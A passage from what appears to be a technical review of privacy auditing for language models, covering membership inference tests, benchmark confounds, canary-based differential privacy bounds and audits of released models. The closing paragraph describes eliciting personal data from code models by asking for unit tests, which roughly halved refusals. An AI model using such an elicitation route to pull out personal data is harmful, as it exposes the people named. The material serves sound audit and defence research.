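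The evidence for the agent itself is weaker. With Qwen3.5-27B, it beat the best single judge by less than one percentage point, or two to three responses out of 350, and its larger lead with Qwen3.6-Plus may come from the stronger model. It also used about 50 times as many tokens as the same model without tools. In a separate comparison, another language model strongly preferred the agent's reports for their evidence and reasoning. But when it compared only the outcomes, it more often favoured versions of the agent without the guard models or without the tool for resolving disagreements. The agent's advantage is a record of its reasoning that a person can check.

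None of these evaluators can tell whether a disclosure is real. As far as Nakka and colleagues know, the information they asked for was not in the Enron emails, so when a model gave a passport number for an Enron employee, it had most likely made the number up. The people labelling the responses would still have been right to call it a disclosure. An auditor who counted those labels as leaks of training data could report hundreds of leaks even if none of the responses contained a memorized record.

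## Tests of whether a given text was in the training data

Extraction tests can find only text that a model reproduces. A membership inference test starts with a text the auditor already has and estimates, from the probabilities the model assigns to it, whether the developer trained on it. For example, someone might test a message about their illness that they once posted to a support forum. The test needs only the message and the model's weights, so auditors can run it even when the training data is secret, but it is hard to get a reliable answer about a single text.

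### Scores based on loss

Most tests start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is the average negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on its training corpus, so a text from the corpus should have a somewhat lower loss than a similar text from outside it. The simplest test labels a text a "member" of the training data if its loss is below a threshold and a "non-member" otherwise.

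However, a text's loss also depends on how hard it is for any model to predict. The standard confidentiality notice at the foot of an email has a low loss whether or not the model trained on that email. A message full of rare surnames and spelling mistakes may have a high loss even if the model trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the loss test's many false positives to this variation in difficulty.

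Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe the usual corrections in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*. The Zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib. Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs a lower loss to count as a member of the training data. The Min-K% score uses only the least probable K% of the tokens. With K set to 20, the score for a 50-token message depends on its ten least probable tokens, which are often names, numbers and unusual phrases. If the model gave even those a fairly high probability, the result is less likely to be explained by the text being easy to predict.

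An auditor can measure a text's difficulty more directly with a reference model, which is a second model that did not train on the text. The auditor compares the text's loss under the two models. If the text is just easy, both losses will be low. However, the reference model must closely resemble the one under test, and Hallinan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether the reference model has itself memorized the text.

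### True and false positives

The auditor turns any of these scores into a yes-or-no answer by picking a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. A more lenient threshold raises both rates.

Researchers often summarize a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. A test with a good AUC can still be useless for showing that a particular text was in the training data, because the AUC includes thresholds at which a large share of non-members would be flagged. Many studies therefore also report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less. Guessing would catch 1% of the members at a false-positive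 rate of 1%.

### Benchmarks that a word counter could pass

To measure these rates, researchers need texts they know were in the training data (members) and texts they know were not (non-members). WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its non-members from articles written after 2023. This gives plausible labels for any model released between those dates, even if its training corpus is secret. Other benchmarks also split patents and Stack Exchange posts by date.

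Articles from different years differ in more than whether they were in the training data. An article about the events of 2023 contains names and dates that no article from 2016 could, so a program that counts words can separate the two groups without running the language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) notes that such "blind" methods can do far better than published membership tests on the same benchmarks. A high AUC on WikiMIA may therefore show only that a test can tell old text from new.

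Wang and colleagues use the checkpoints that some developers save during training to separate members from non-members. Text the model processed before the checkpoint counts as a member, and text it processed afterwards counts as a non-member. Both come from the same distribution, so neither group is newer or better written. The method requires a public corpus and public checkpoints, which limits it to models such as Pythia and OLMo.

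Besides dates, the choice of non-members can also distort a test's results. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested the loss score on twelve famous lines from literature and history, using the smallest OLMo 2 model. With the same members and model, the AUC was 0.83 when the non-members were the same lines with a word changed and 0.94 when they were newly composed prose.

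Changing a word also biases the comparison. In a larger set of sentences from the middle of six novels, the original had a lower loss than its edited version in more than 90% of pairs. The gap was about the same whether the original occurred once in the training corpus or a hundred times, so it mostly reflected the novelist's better choice of word. An auditor who compares a private letter with a reworded copy would have the same problem. Replacing a phone number with a random one should be safer, because no digit fits the sentence better than another.

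Nik Khah also counted how often each sentence occurred in OLMo 2's main training corpus. The loss test did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies (AUC 0.57) than on those with fewer than ten (0.66). It worked well only on the famous lines, which typically had about 1,200 copies. The AUC of 0.83 for those lines is a rough estimate because there were so few of them.

### OLMo-Detect

*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents the most careful benchmark so far, built from the public training data of OLMo 2. It covers nine kinds of text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training. Mid-training is the stage between the other two, in which the developer uses smaller amounts of selected data.

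The non-members come from the same sources as the members. Some are from test sets that Ai2 held back, and others are documents it had but did not use. Where Ai2 kept only documents above a quality cutoff, the researchers chose non-members just below the cutoff and members just above it.

They then checked every run of 13 consecutive tokens in each candidate non-member against an index of the training data, and removed the candidate if 20% or more of its runs appeared there. An earlier benchmark had allowed up to 80%. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.31%.

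Finally, the researchers searched for a set of members that matched the non-members in length, vocabulary and, where possible, date. To check the match, they trained a word-counting classifier to tell the two groups apart without access to the model. Its average AUC was 0.50, which is chance level, and its AUC for each kind of text was within 0.02 of that.

On this benchmark, 18 membership tests did poorly. The table shows the average AUC of some of them across four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters.

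| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.65 |
| Zlib | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++, a later refinement of Min-K% | 0.56 |
| Best test trained on labelled examples | 0.68 |
| Same test on a kind of text it had not trained on | 0.61 |

None of the newer methods beat Zlib, which dates from the GPT-2 study. The average score across all the tests that needed no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and hardly rose further for larger models.

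The type of text mattered more than the training stage. For the eight best tests, the average AUC was 0.86 on curated maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition does not explain the difference, because the web pages occurred nine times each in the training data and were still harder to detect than maths problems that occurred once or twice. The closest the benchmark has to personal data is WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The same tests had an AUC of 0.62 on conversations used for supervised fine-tuning and 0.50, no better than guessing, on those used in a later stage of post-training. A test that works on maths problems may therefore be useless on the kind of text that matters in a privacy audit.

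Shi and colleagues also ran the tests on a version with randomly chosen members that no longer matched the non-members. One test's AUC changed by 0.42. On the same set of web pages about maths, the loss test's AUC rose by 0.29 while the Zlib test's fell by 0.31. When the training corpus is secret, auditors usually cannot match the two groups, so they cannot tell whether a measured AUC is too high or too low.

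### Thousands of reference models

All these tests take little compute, so their failure might reflect weak methods rather than a lack of evidence in the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) investigated this by running the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), one of the strongest known tests, at a scale that nobody had tried before.

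LiRA needs many reference models, each trained on a different random half of a dataset. Any given text is in the training data of about half of them. The auditor calculates its loss under every model, fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on it and another to the losses from those that did not, and checks which curve better fits the loss under the target model:

LiRA score = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

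A score above 1 points to membership. Because every text has its own pair of curves, easy texts no longer get an advantage.

The team trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each. Every attack used 128 reference models, and doubling that number raised the AUC by only 0.2%. When each model made one pass through a typical amount of data for its size, about 20 tokens per parameter, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's was 0.553. A single pass through a smaller dataset could make membership easier to detect. The AUC was 0.753 for a model with 140 million parameters that trained on about a million documents, a seventh of the typical amount.

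These results are better than guessing, so training does leave evidence. But a single pass over millions of documents changes the loss on any one of them so little that the two bell curves largely overlap. For many texts, the test's result depended on the order in which the model happened to process its training data. Longer texts and those that came late in training were easier to detect. Repetition also made texts easier to detect. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Organizations often make several passes when they fine-tune a model on their own records, which probably makes those records easier to detect.

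Hayes and colleagues then found that correctly identifying a text as a member does not mean that the model will reveal it. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, 713 were members, whereas guessing would have found about 500. They could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50.

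An outside auditor could not run this test on a large released model, because it would require training dozens of models of similar size on data that only the developer has.

### Deciding membership by coin flip

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created nearly ideal conditions for a test with a single reference model. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, but replaced 0.2% of it with new documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, flipping a coin to choose which document in each pair to insert. The reference was Ai2's released model, which had not been trained on either document in any pair.

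For documents inserted once, comparing the model with a copy whose training data differed only in the documents under test gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 3.8% of the documents that were in the training data. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%. No real auditor has such a copy, however, and without any reference model the AUC stayed within 0.07 of chance.

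Repetition made documents much easier to detect. The test caught most of the inserted scientific papers once each had appeared between four and eight times. This does not contradict Nik Khah's finding that hundreds of copies made no difference, since he tested single sentences without a reference model. In the finished chat model, the average effect of inserting a document was still 89% as large as it was before assistant training.

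The experiment also showed how a test can wrongly flag a text. Papers that the researchers had held back became easier for the retrained model to predict because it had been trained on similar papers. This effect was almost twice as large as the further improvement from training on the papers themselves. Close copies can cause even more false matches. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), the rate at which a test wrongly identified Wikipedia passages as training data rose from 1.40% to 81.00% when the training data contained near-duplicates of them.

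Near-duplicates are common in personal data, because people send the same CV to many employers and email replies quote the original message. A positive result for one letter may mean that the model trained on another letter with the same signature. That may be enough to show that the model has seen the phone number in the signature, but it does not prove that the developer had the letter being tested.

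Tests can give much stronger evidence that a model trained on a collection than that it trained on a single document. With 13 of their matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at the 5% significance level. A publisher with thousands of articles might be able to assemble suitable pairs, but a person with one forum post cannot.

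### Passages that contain email addresses

In their study of personal identifiers, Luo and colleagues also ran eight membership tests on about 24,500 passages in 25 languages, each containing an email address. The tests included Zlib, Min-K% and a new one that replaces the names, addresses and numbers in a passage with invented ones to see whether the model gives the original passage a higher probability.

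Average AUCs for the largest mGPT model were between 0.50 and 0.60. These averages are slightly inflated because the researchers replaced any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC, so random variation could only raise the average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the tests correctly identified between 1.3% and 1.7% of the members.

Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that the practical privacy risk is limited. The results show that these tests are of little use to someone trying to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's details, but the results are weak evidence about what the model has stored. Luo and colleagues used BLOOM as the reference, a different multilingual model with its own training data, and Banaei and colleagues have since shown that tests without a close reference can miss evidence that tests with a better reference detect. Most of the tests also average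 over the whole passage, in which the address is only a few tokens.

### A test that needs only text

Companies that offer a model only through their own service often hide its token probabilities. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate these probabilities word by word. For each word in a text, they give the model everything that comes before it, collect 10 to 100 suggestions for the next word, and check how many match the real one, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They then repeat the process with texts known to be in the training data placed before the tested text, and again with texts known not to be, because the two kinds of prefix shift the probabilities differently depending on whether the tested text was in the training data.

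The high AUC reported for GPT-5-Chat, 0.91, cannot be read as a measure of membership alone, because it comes from an updated version of WikiMIA in which dates can still help separate members from non-members. On Pythia 6.9B, whose training corpus is public, the method scored about 0.85 on WikiMIA but only 0.57 on general web pages from the Pile and 0.56 on posts from the forum Hacker News.

The method also depends on correctly labelled examples for the prefixes. In one test, mislabelling 6 of the 14 examples reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.49. Testing each short text took about a thousand requests and cost between 30 cents and just over a dollar. Partial credit for similar words makes no sense for phone numbers, and Niu and colleagues themselves switched to exact matching for numbers in maths problems. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read the probabilities directly and does not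 need this procedure.

### One person's record

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the texts it flags. In a hypothetical example, a test catches 10% of members (texts that were in the training data) and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. An auditor runs it on 100,000 private messages, 100 of which are members. The test flags 10 of the members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members, so only about 1% of the flagged messages were in the training data.

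The general formula, with π for the share of members among the texts tested, is

Pr(member | flagged) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The same invented test gives very different answers for different starting points.

| Chance of membership before the test | Chance after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
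| 1 in 10 | 53% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% |

In the last row, most of the evidence for membership existed before the test. If a page was public for years and the developer is known to have used a large web crawl, the auditor already has good reason to suspect that the model trained on it. The test is too weak for a private message, where it would have to supply nearly all the evidence. If the prior odds of membership are 1 in 1,000, a test that catches 10% of members could wrongly flag only about one non-member in 90,000 for the auditor to be 90% sure that a flagged message was in the training data. Confirming such a low rate would take hundreds of thousands of comparable messages known to be absent from the corpus.

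A false-positive rate is an average over many texts. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this rate gives no formal guarantee for any individual verdict. A message that resembles thousands of others in the training data may be much more likely to produce a false positive than the average suggests. On present evidence, a positive result can justify asking the developer about a record, but it cannot prove that the record was in the corpus. Stronger proof requires other evidence, such as a long unguessable string that the model reproduces or a canary planted before training.

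A negative result proves even less. At the 1% false-positive rate, the simpler test by Banaei and colleagues missed 96.2% of the members, so a negative result would lower a document's chance of being in the training data only from 50% to about 49%. The result also applies only to the text the auditor tested. A person's forum post may never have been in the corpus, but the model may have learned their phone number from an old club newsletter they have forgotten.

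## Planted records and measured privacy bounds

An auditor who controls the training can plant artificial records, called canaries, in the data. This avoids the mismatch between members and non-members that distorts many membership benchmarks. For example, the auditor invents 1,000 customer records, flips a coin for each, and adds a record to the training data only if its coin lands heads. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether the model trained on them. Because the records don't describe real people, the auditor can also repeat them in the data and publish them afterwards without exposing anyone.

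### What differential privacy guarantees

Canaries are also the standard way to check differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about a training procedure. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Training is random, so the same data can produce different outcomes. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for failures of that limit, such as 1 in 100,000. If δ is zero, adding someone's record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1, and about 55 times when ε is 4.

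Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the software works out how each record in a random batch would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Developers then use a proof to calculate ε and δ from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of records in each batch.

The guarantee protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each email is a record and someone's phone number appears in 50 emails, the ε for all 50 together is 50 times as large, so a strict value of 0.1 per email becomes 5.

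### Turning an attack into a lower bound

The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and a successful attack gives a lower one. Let S be the set of models for which a membership test flags a particular canary. If the canary was in the data, the chance of getting such a model is the test's true-positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition therefore requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which means

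ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Panda, Tang and colleagues (*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, 2025) planted canaries while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 49.6% of their best canaries but only 4.2% of the random kind common in earlier work. With δ at zero and sampling error ignored, these results give lower bounds on ε of ln(49.6), or about 3.9, and ln(4.2), or about 1.4. This model had no privacy guarantee to check, but the comparison shows how much a poor choice of canary can understate leakage.

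A real audit has to account for chance variation in the measured rates. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the usual method, which replaces the measured false-positive rate with an upper confidence bound and the true-positive rate with a lower one. If an auditor plants 500 canaries and holds back another 500, a false-positive rate of 1% means that only five held-back canaries were mistaken for planted ones. At 95% confidence for the two rates together, the false-positive rate could be as high as 2.3% and the true-positive rate as low as 45%, so the bound falls from 3.9 to about 3.0. A δ of 1 in 100,000 makes no visible difference to this calculation.

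Strictly, the definition concerns one canary over many training runs. Auditors traditionally repeated the training, often thousands of times, adding or leaving out a single canary at random (Dagréou, Dorseuil et al., 2026, *Detectability without Interference*). This takes far too much computation for a large model. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to get a valid bound from one run with many canaries. The auditor guesses which canaries were included and can abstain on doubtful cases. When δ is zero, each guess has at most an e^ε / (1 + e^ε) probability of being right, so a high enough score rules out small values of ε.

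The number of guesses limits how high a lower bound on ε an auditor can establish. If ε is 3.05, an attacker has about a 1% chance of getting all 100 guesses right, so even with a perfect score, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 3.05, at 99% confidence. δ matters slightly more here because the allowance for failure applies to every canary. Panda and colleagues, who made 100 guesses with δ at 1 in 100,000, give the limit as 2.99.

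### Designing canaries

Each of Panda and colleagues' canaries for Qwen was an ordinary passage followed by one secret token. They varied how they chose that token.

| Secret token | Canaries detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% |
| The one the model thinks least likely | 7.2% |
| One of the rarest in the data | 15.0% |
| One that rarely follows the token before it | 19.2% |
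| A new token that appears nowhere else | 49.6% |

A model stores a separate row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears only in canaries, only the canaries train its row, which makes their effect easy to detect. The 49.6% figure approximates the worst case, which differential privacy is designed to limit. It does not estimate how many customer records an attacker could identify, because no real email contains such a token.

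Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, made canaries that look more like real records. They prompted Google's Gemma 3 to write realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000, and raised the sampling temperature to make the text unusual. They then fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the Enron emails with 3,000 of these canaries included and another 3,000 held back. Canaries written at high temperatures were the easiest to detect in a membership test. Moderate temperatures worked best for reconstruction, in which the model had to complete the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50. An auditor who wants to measure the worst case for both attacks therefore needs canaries written at different temperatures.

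### Why measured values fall below the guarantee

Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned models with differential privacy that guaranteed an ε of at most 4. For GPT-2, their best canaries gave a lower bound of about 1 at 99% confidence, while random canaries gave 0. If the software worked as intended, the true ε was between about 1 and 4. A lower bound above 4 would have revealed a bug or a mistake in the proof.

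The gap comes partly from the cap of 2.99 and partly from access. The proof allows for an attacker who sees the model after every training step, whereas the auditors used only the finished model's token probabilities. Training details and canary design also matter. The table shows bounds at 95% confidence for GPT-2 on a set of conversations, all with new-token canaries and a guarantee of 4.

| Setup | Measured lower bound on ε |
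|---|---|
| Main setup: 1,000 steps, each using 10% of the records | 0.84 |
| 100 steps | 0.91 |
| 10 steps | 0 |
| Each step uses 1% of the records | 0.43 |
| Ordinary text before the secret, instead of random tokens | 0.63 |
| Training and testing on the whole canary, not just the secret | 0 |

In the main setup, the model processed each canary about 100 times. The audit detected no leakage when training lasted ten steps and the model processed each canary about once. That is closer to how developers pretrain large models.

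Auditing with a single run also loses information. Dagréou and colleagues point out that similar canaries interfere with one another, because training on one changes the model's score for the next. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) notes that reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess loses more information. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that computer-optimized canaries gave bounds several times higher on image models, but the gains were less consistent when the privacy guarantee was strict.

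A low measurement may therefore mean only that the audit was weak. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated this by fine-tuning a smaller Gemma 3 on the Enron emails with very little noise. They measured leakage with μ, a number used in a variant called Gaussian differential privacy:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. Their warning level was a μ of 1.35, which corresponds to correctly identifying 75% of members with a 25% false positive rate, or to an ε of ln(3), about 1.1. Only their own canaries exceeded this level, so an auditor using any of the older designs would have seen no cause for concern, even though the formal guarantee for that run was a meaningless μ of about 13,000.

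### Random strings already in the data

Canaries must be inserted before training, so they cannot be added to a model that is already public. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) instead use random strings already in the training data, such as cryptocurrency wallet addresses and hashes, the fixed-length codes that software computes from files. Programmers often post these strings in code and on forums.

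For each hash in the training data, the auditor generates, for instance, 31 new ones in the same format and puts each into the same surrounding text. The auditor then ranks all 32 versions by how strongly the model favours them. Any of the 32 could equally well have been the original, so this takes the place of the coin flip. Guessing would put the real hash first 3.1% of the time. With c candidates and δ at zero, differential privacy limits that chance to

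e^ε / (c − 1 + e^ε)

For 32 candidates, the limit is 8% when ε is 1 and 64% when ε is 4. This version of the guarantee compares datasets that differ by the replacement of one record, so its ε is not directly comparable with the ε for adding or removing a record.

Rossi and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models that they had fine-tuned for 20 passes on 197 such strings. The table gives the average lower bounds for Pythia 1B.

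| Guaranteed ε | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 2.18 |
| No guarantee | 0.98 | 2.33 | 3.78 |

A correct answer is stronger evidence when there are more candidates, because it is harder to get by luck. But the measured privacy bound for a model with an almost worthless guarantee of 100 is still only slightly higher than for one with a guarantee of 5.

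To calculate such a bound for a released model, an auditor must know which strings were in its corpus. Each string should also belong to a single record, or the result will reflect the combined effect of several records. The replacement strings must match the format of the originals exactly, because the researchers found that mismatched capitalization produced false positives.

The same strings can help answer the simpler question of whether a model was trained on a particular collection. The auditor needs the collection but not the rest of the corpus. Rossi and colleagues took 100 strings from each collection and tested released Pythia and OLMo models. All 31 tests on collections from the training data gave p-values below 0.01. The seven tests on held-out data gave p-values from 0.066 to 0.96, so there were no false positives, though seven tests is a small sample.

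Personal records seldom contain hashes. The researchers found 13,182 in the Pile's code from GitHub but only four in its Enron emails. Phone numbers are a poor substitute, because a randomly generated one may fall outside the blocks that companies use or belong to someone else in the corpus. A bound measured on hashes also does not show how readily the model reveals a phone number.

### Correcting for differences between the groups

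Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, propose a method that works with ordinary text. The auditor needs some texts known to be in the training data and others known not to be, but the two groups need not match. The researchers compare this to an observational study in medicine, where patients were not randomly assigned to treatments and the analysis has to correct for differences between the treatment groups.

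The correction uses a propensity score, the probability that a text belongs to the member group, judging by the text alone. The auditor estimates it with a classifier that has no access to the model under test. A score of 0.5 means that membership can't be predicted from the text, so the procedure keeps every correct guess about it. A score of 0.8 means the odds of membership are already four to one, so the procedure keeps a correct guess with probability one in four. At 0.99, it keeps about one in 99. The auditor then calculates the bound from the remaining guesses, much as in an audit with planted canaries.

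Cebere and colleagues tried this on a small GPT-2 that they fine-tuned for many passes on Wikipedia text. They used text from another GPT-2 as the non-members.

| Passes through the data | μ without correction | μ with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.73 | 0.17–0.21 |
| 75 | 1.40 | 0.50–0.58 |
| 150 | 1.86 | 0.67–0.76 |

The ranges cover six ways of estimating the propensity score. At 150 passes, the uncorrected μ corresponds to identifying 32% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and the lowest corrected value corresponds to 5%. Correcting for the difference between real and generated text therefore removes most of the apparent leakage.

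No correction can help if the groups are too different. Cebere and colleagues examined the Enron emails and the collection of spam that Hayes and colleagues had paired in their extraction study. A classifier could separate the two with an AUC of about 0.98 without querying any language model, and the corrected lower bound fell to 0. Pythia may still leak information from the Enron emails, but this comparison cannot measure it.

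The method also assumes that the membership labels are correct, that the texts are independent of one another (emails in a thread are not), and that the propensity scores do not understate the difference between the groups. Auditors can look for evidence against the scores but cannot prove them correct. They need certainty about only a sample of the corpus, but even that is hard to get when the developer discloses nothing.

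### Private fine-tuning under attack

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured what the guarantee achieves when an organization fine-tunes a public model on its own records. They used six datasets, four fine-tuning methods and several models, mainly Pythia 1B. The table shows the AUC of membership tests on Enron emails from the Pile's validation set, which was not in Pythia's pretraining data.

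| Fine-tuning method | No guarantee | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 8, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Prefix tuning, which trains extra numerical inputs | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The stronger attack compares the model with another that the attacker has fine-tuned in the same way on similar emails. The simpler attack compares it with the original Pythia 1B, which anyone can download. Without a privacy guarantee, even the simpler attack reached at least 0.97 on these emails. With ε at 8, the simpler attack did little better than guessing, but the stronger one could still identify many members.

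Some results at ε = 0.1 are too high to be explained by the leakage the guarantee allows. Swapping a member and a non-member changes two records, so if membership is random, the odds that the member scores higher cannot exceed e^0.2, or about 1.22 to 1. That limits the expected AUC to about 0.55, plus a small addition for δ. But the stronger attack reached 0.66 on Enron emails and 0.80 on GitHub code when all the weights were fine-tuned. These AUCs should not be treated as measures of leakage alone, because the members and non-members may have differed in other ways, related passages may have affected one another's scores, or the private training may not have worked as intended.

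Marek and colleagues conclude that records leak more when they resemble the model's pretraining data, even if they were not part of it. The averages at an ε of 8 support this only weakly, with an AUC of 0.78 for similar data and 0.73 for different data. When only the last layer was fine-tuned, the AUC was lower for similar data (0.70) than for different data (0.87). The evidence that LoRA leaks less than fine-tuning all the weights is more consistent, and in several comparisons LoRA leaked less even when the models predicted new text about equally well.

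The researchers also planted canaries and measured their exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that the model ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10, while canaries it has not memorized average about 1.44. With ε at 0.1, a strict privacy guarantee, exposure was close to 1.44, so this test showed almost no sign of memorization.

None of this protects the original model's pretraining data. After most kinds of private fine-tuning, Pythia 1B could still reproduce more than 460 of the pretraining passages the researchers tested. Prefix tuning with ε at 0.1 reduced the number only to around 430. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with a strict privacy guarantee can limit what the model reveals about its patients, but the model may still reveal phone numbers it memorized from the web.

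## Auditing a released model when its training data are secret

Without the training corpus, an auditor who has a model's weights can still prompt the model freely but has much less to compare the results with.

### How the missing corpus distorts results

An auditor without the training data cannot prompt the model with true prefixes from it, so the audit underestimates leakage. Prompt templates containing a person's name are a poor substitute, especially for extracting phone numbers.

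Some evaluations instead use a public collection that most developers have probably trained on. *aiXamine* (2026), for example, includes tests that ask models for email addresses from the Enron collection. On a scale where 100 is best, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.5 without examples in the prompt and 82.5 with five. The examples may have helped it guess how Enron formed its addresses rather than recall them. Widely copied emails are also a poor guide to what a model has learned from one person's web page.

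The auditor cannot check whether an output appears in the training data. Counting every string that looks like personal data greatly overstates leakage, since most are made up. Counting only strings that also appear in a public source usually understates it, because much training data is no longer public or never was, although chance matches raise the count.

Auditors also lack a comparison group of people or texts known to be absent from the corpus. Without one, they count correct guesses as leaks and overestimate memorization, especially of email addresses. The main benchmark in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) derives each person's name from their address, so alice.smith becomes Alice Smith, and the study needed separate control versions to distinguish exposure from guessing. In membership tests, a mismatched comparison group can bias the result in either direction.

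A leakage rate should be the number of leaked identifiers divided by the number in the training corpus, but the auditor doesn't know the second number. A hundred leaked phone numbers would be 1% of the total if the corpus held 10,000 and 0.001% if it held ten million. Auditors therefore divide by the number of prompts or outputs. That rate doesn't consistently overstate or understate leakage, but it depends on which prompts the auditor chooses and falls if they add prompts that are unlikely to elicit identifiers.

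### Other places to look

| Evidence | What a match proves | What a non-match proves | Deleted or unpublished data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The value is online now | Very little, since search engines cover only part of the web | Misses both |
| Archived web crawl | The page was public on a known date | The archive has no copy | Keeps many deleted pages, misses unpublished data |
| Public code search | The value is in a public repository now | The search did not find it in current public code | Misses deleted and private repositories |
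| Merged public datasets | The value was in text that developers often train on | Those datasets lack it | Keep pages deleted since, miss private and newer data |
| The person concerned | The value is correct | It is wrong for that person, or out of date | Covers both, if the person remembers |

None of these matches proves that the developer collected the value, or that the model memorized it instead of guessing it. A long matching passage is still strong evidence, but a short matching identifier is much weaker evidence.

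A page can be the source of a model's output only if it existed before the developer collected the training data, and a live search often doesn't show whether it did. Pages published after the model's release may contain text that the model wrote, so an auditor could wrongly confirm an invented number by finding it on a page where someone had posted the model's output.

Public sources work worst for people who have taken their details down or never published them, and these people may have the most reason to object to a leak.

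Misses and chance matches can also cancel out. Suppose a model outputs N different phone numbers and has memorized L of them. If a search finds a share s of the memorized numbers and a share f of the others, the number of confirmed values is

C = s × L + f × (N − L)

In an invented example, the model outputs 1,000 numbers, 50 of them memorized. The search flags 60% of the memorized ones (30) and 2% of the other 950 (19). The auditor reports 49 leaks, close to the true count of 50, but 19 of those are false and 20 real ones are missing.

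Searching for made-up numbers in the same format gives an estimate of f. The auditor cannot estimate s without the corpus, but it cannot be more than 1, so apart from sampling error

L ≥ (C − f × N) / (1 − f)

In the example, this gives a lower bound of about 30. The raw count of 49 is not a safe lower bound, although auditors often present such counts as one.

### Personal data in generated code

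*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) audited code generation by five models, using GitHub, the largest public host of program code, as a substitute for their training data. Three of the models are open-weight: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

Instead of asking for personal data directly, the researchers had each model write code for a realistic task, such as an app that handles customer records, and then write unit tests for it. A unit test runs a piece of code on sample inputs, so the model had to fill in names, phone numbers or passwords. The prompts included realistic templates and fragments to discourage placeholders like "John Doe". Without the unit tests, the refusal rate rose from 35% to 70%, and the researchers recovered only 23 of 99 leaks that the full method had found.

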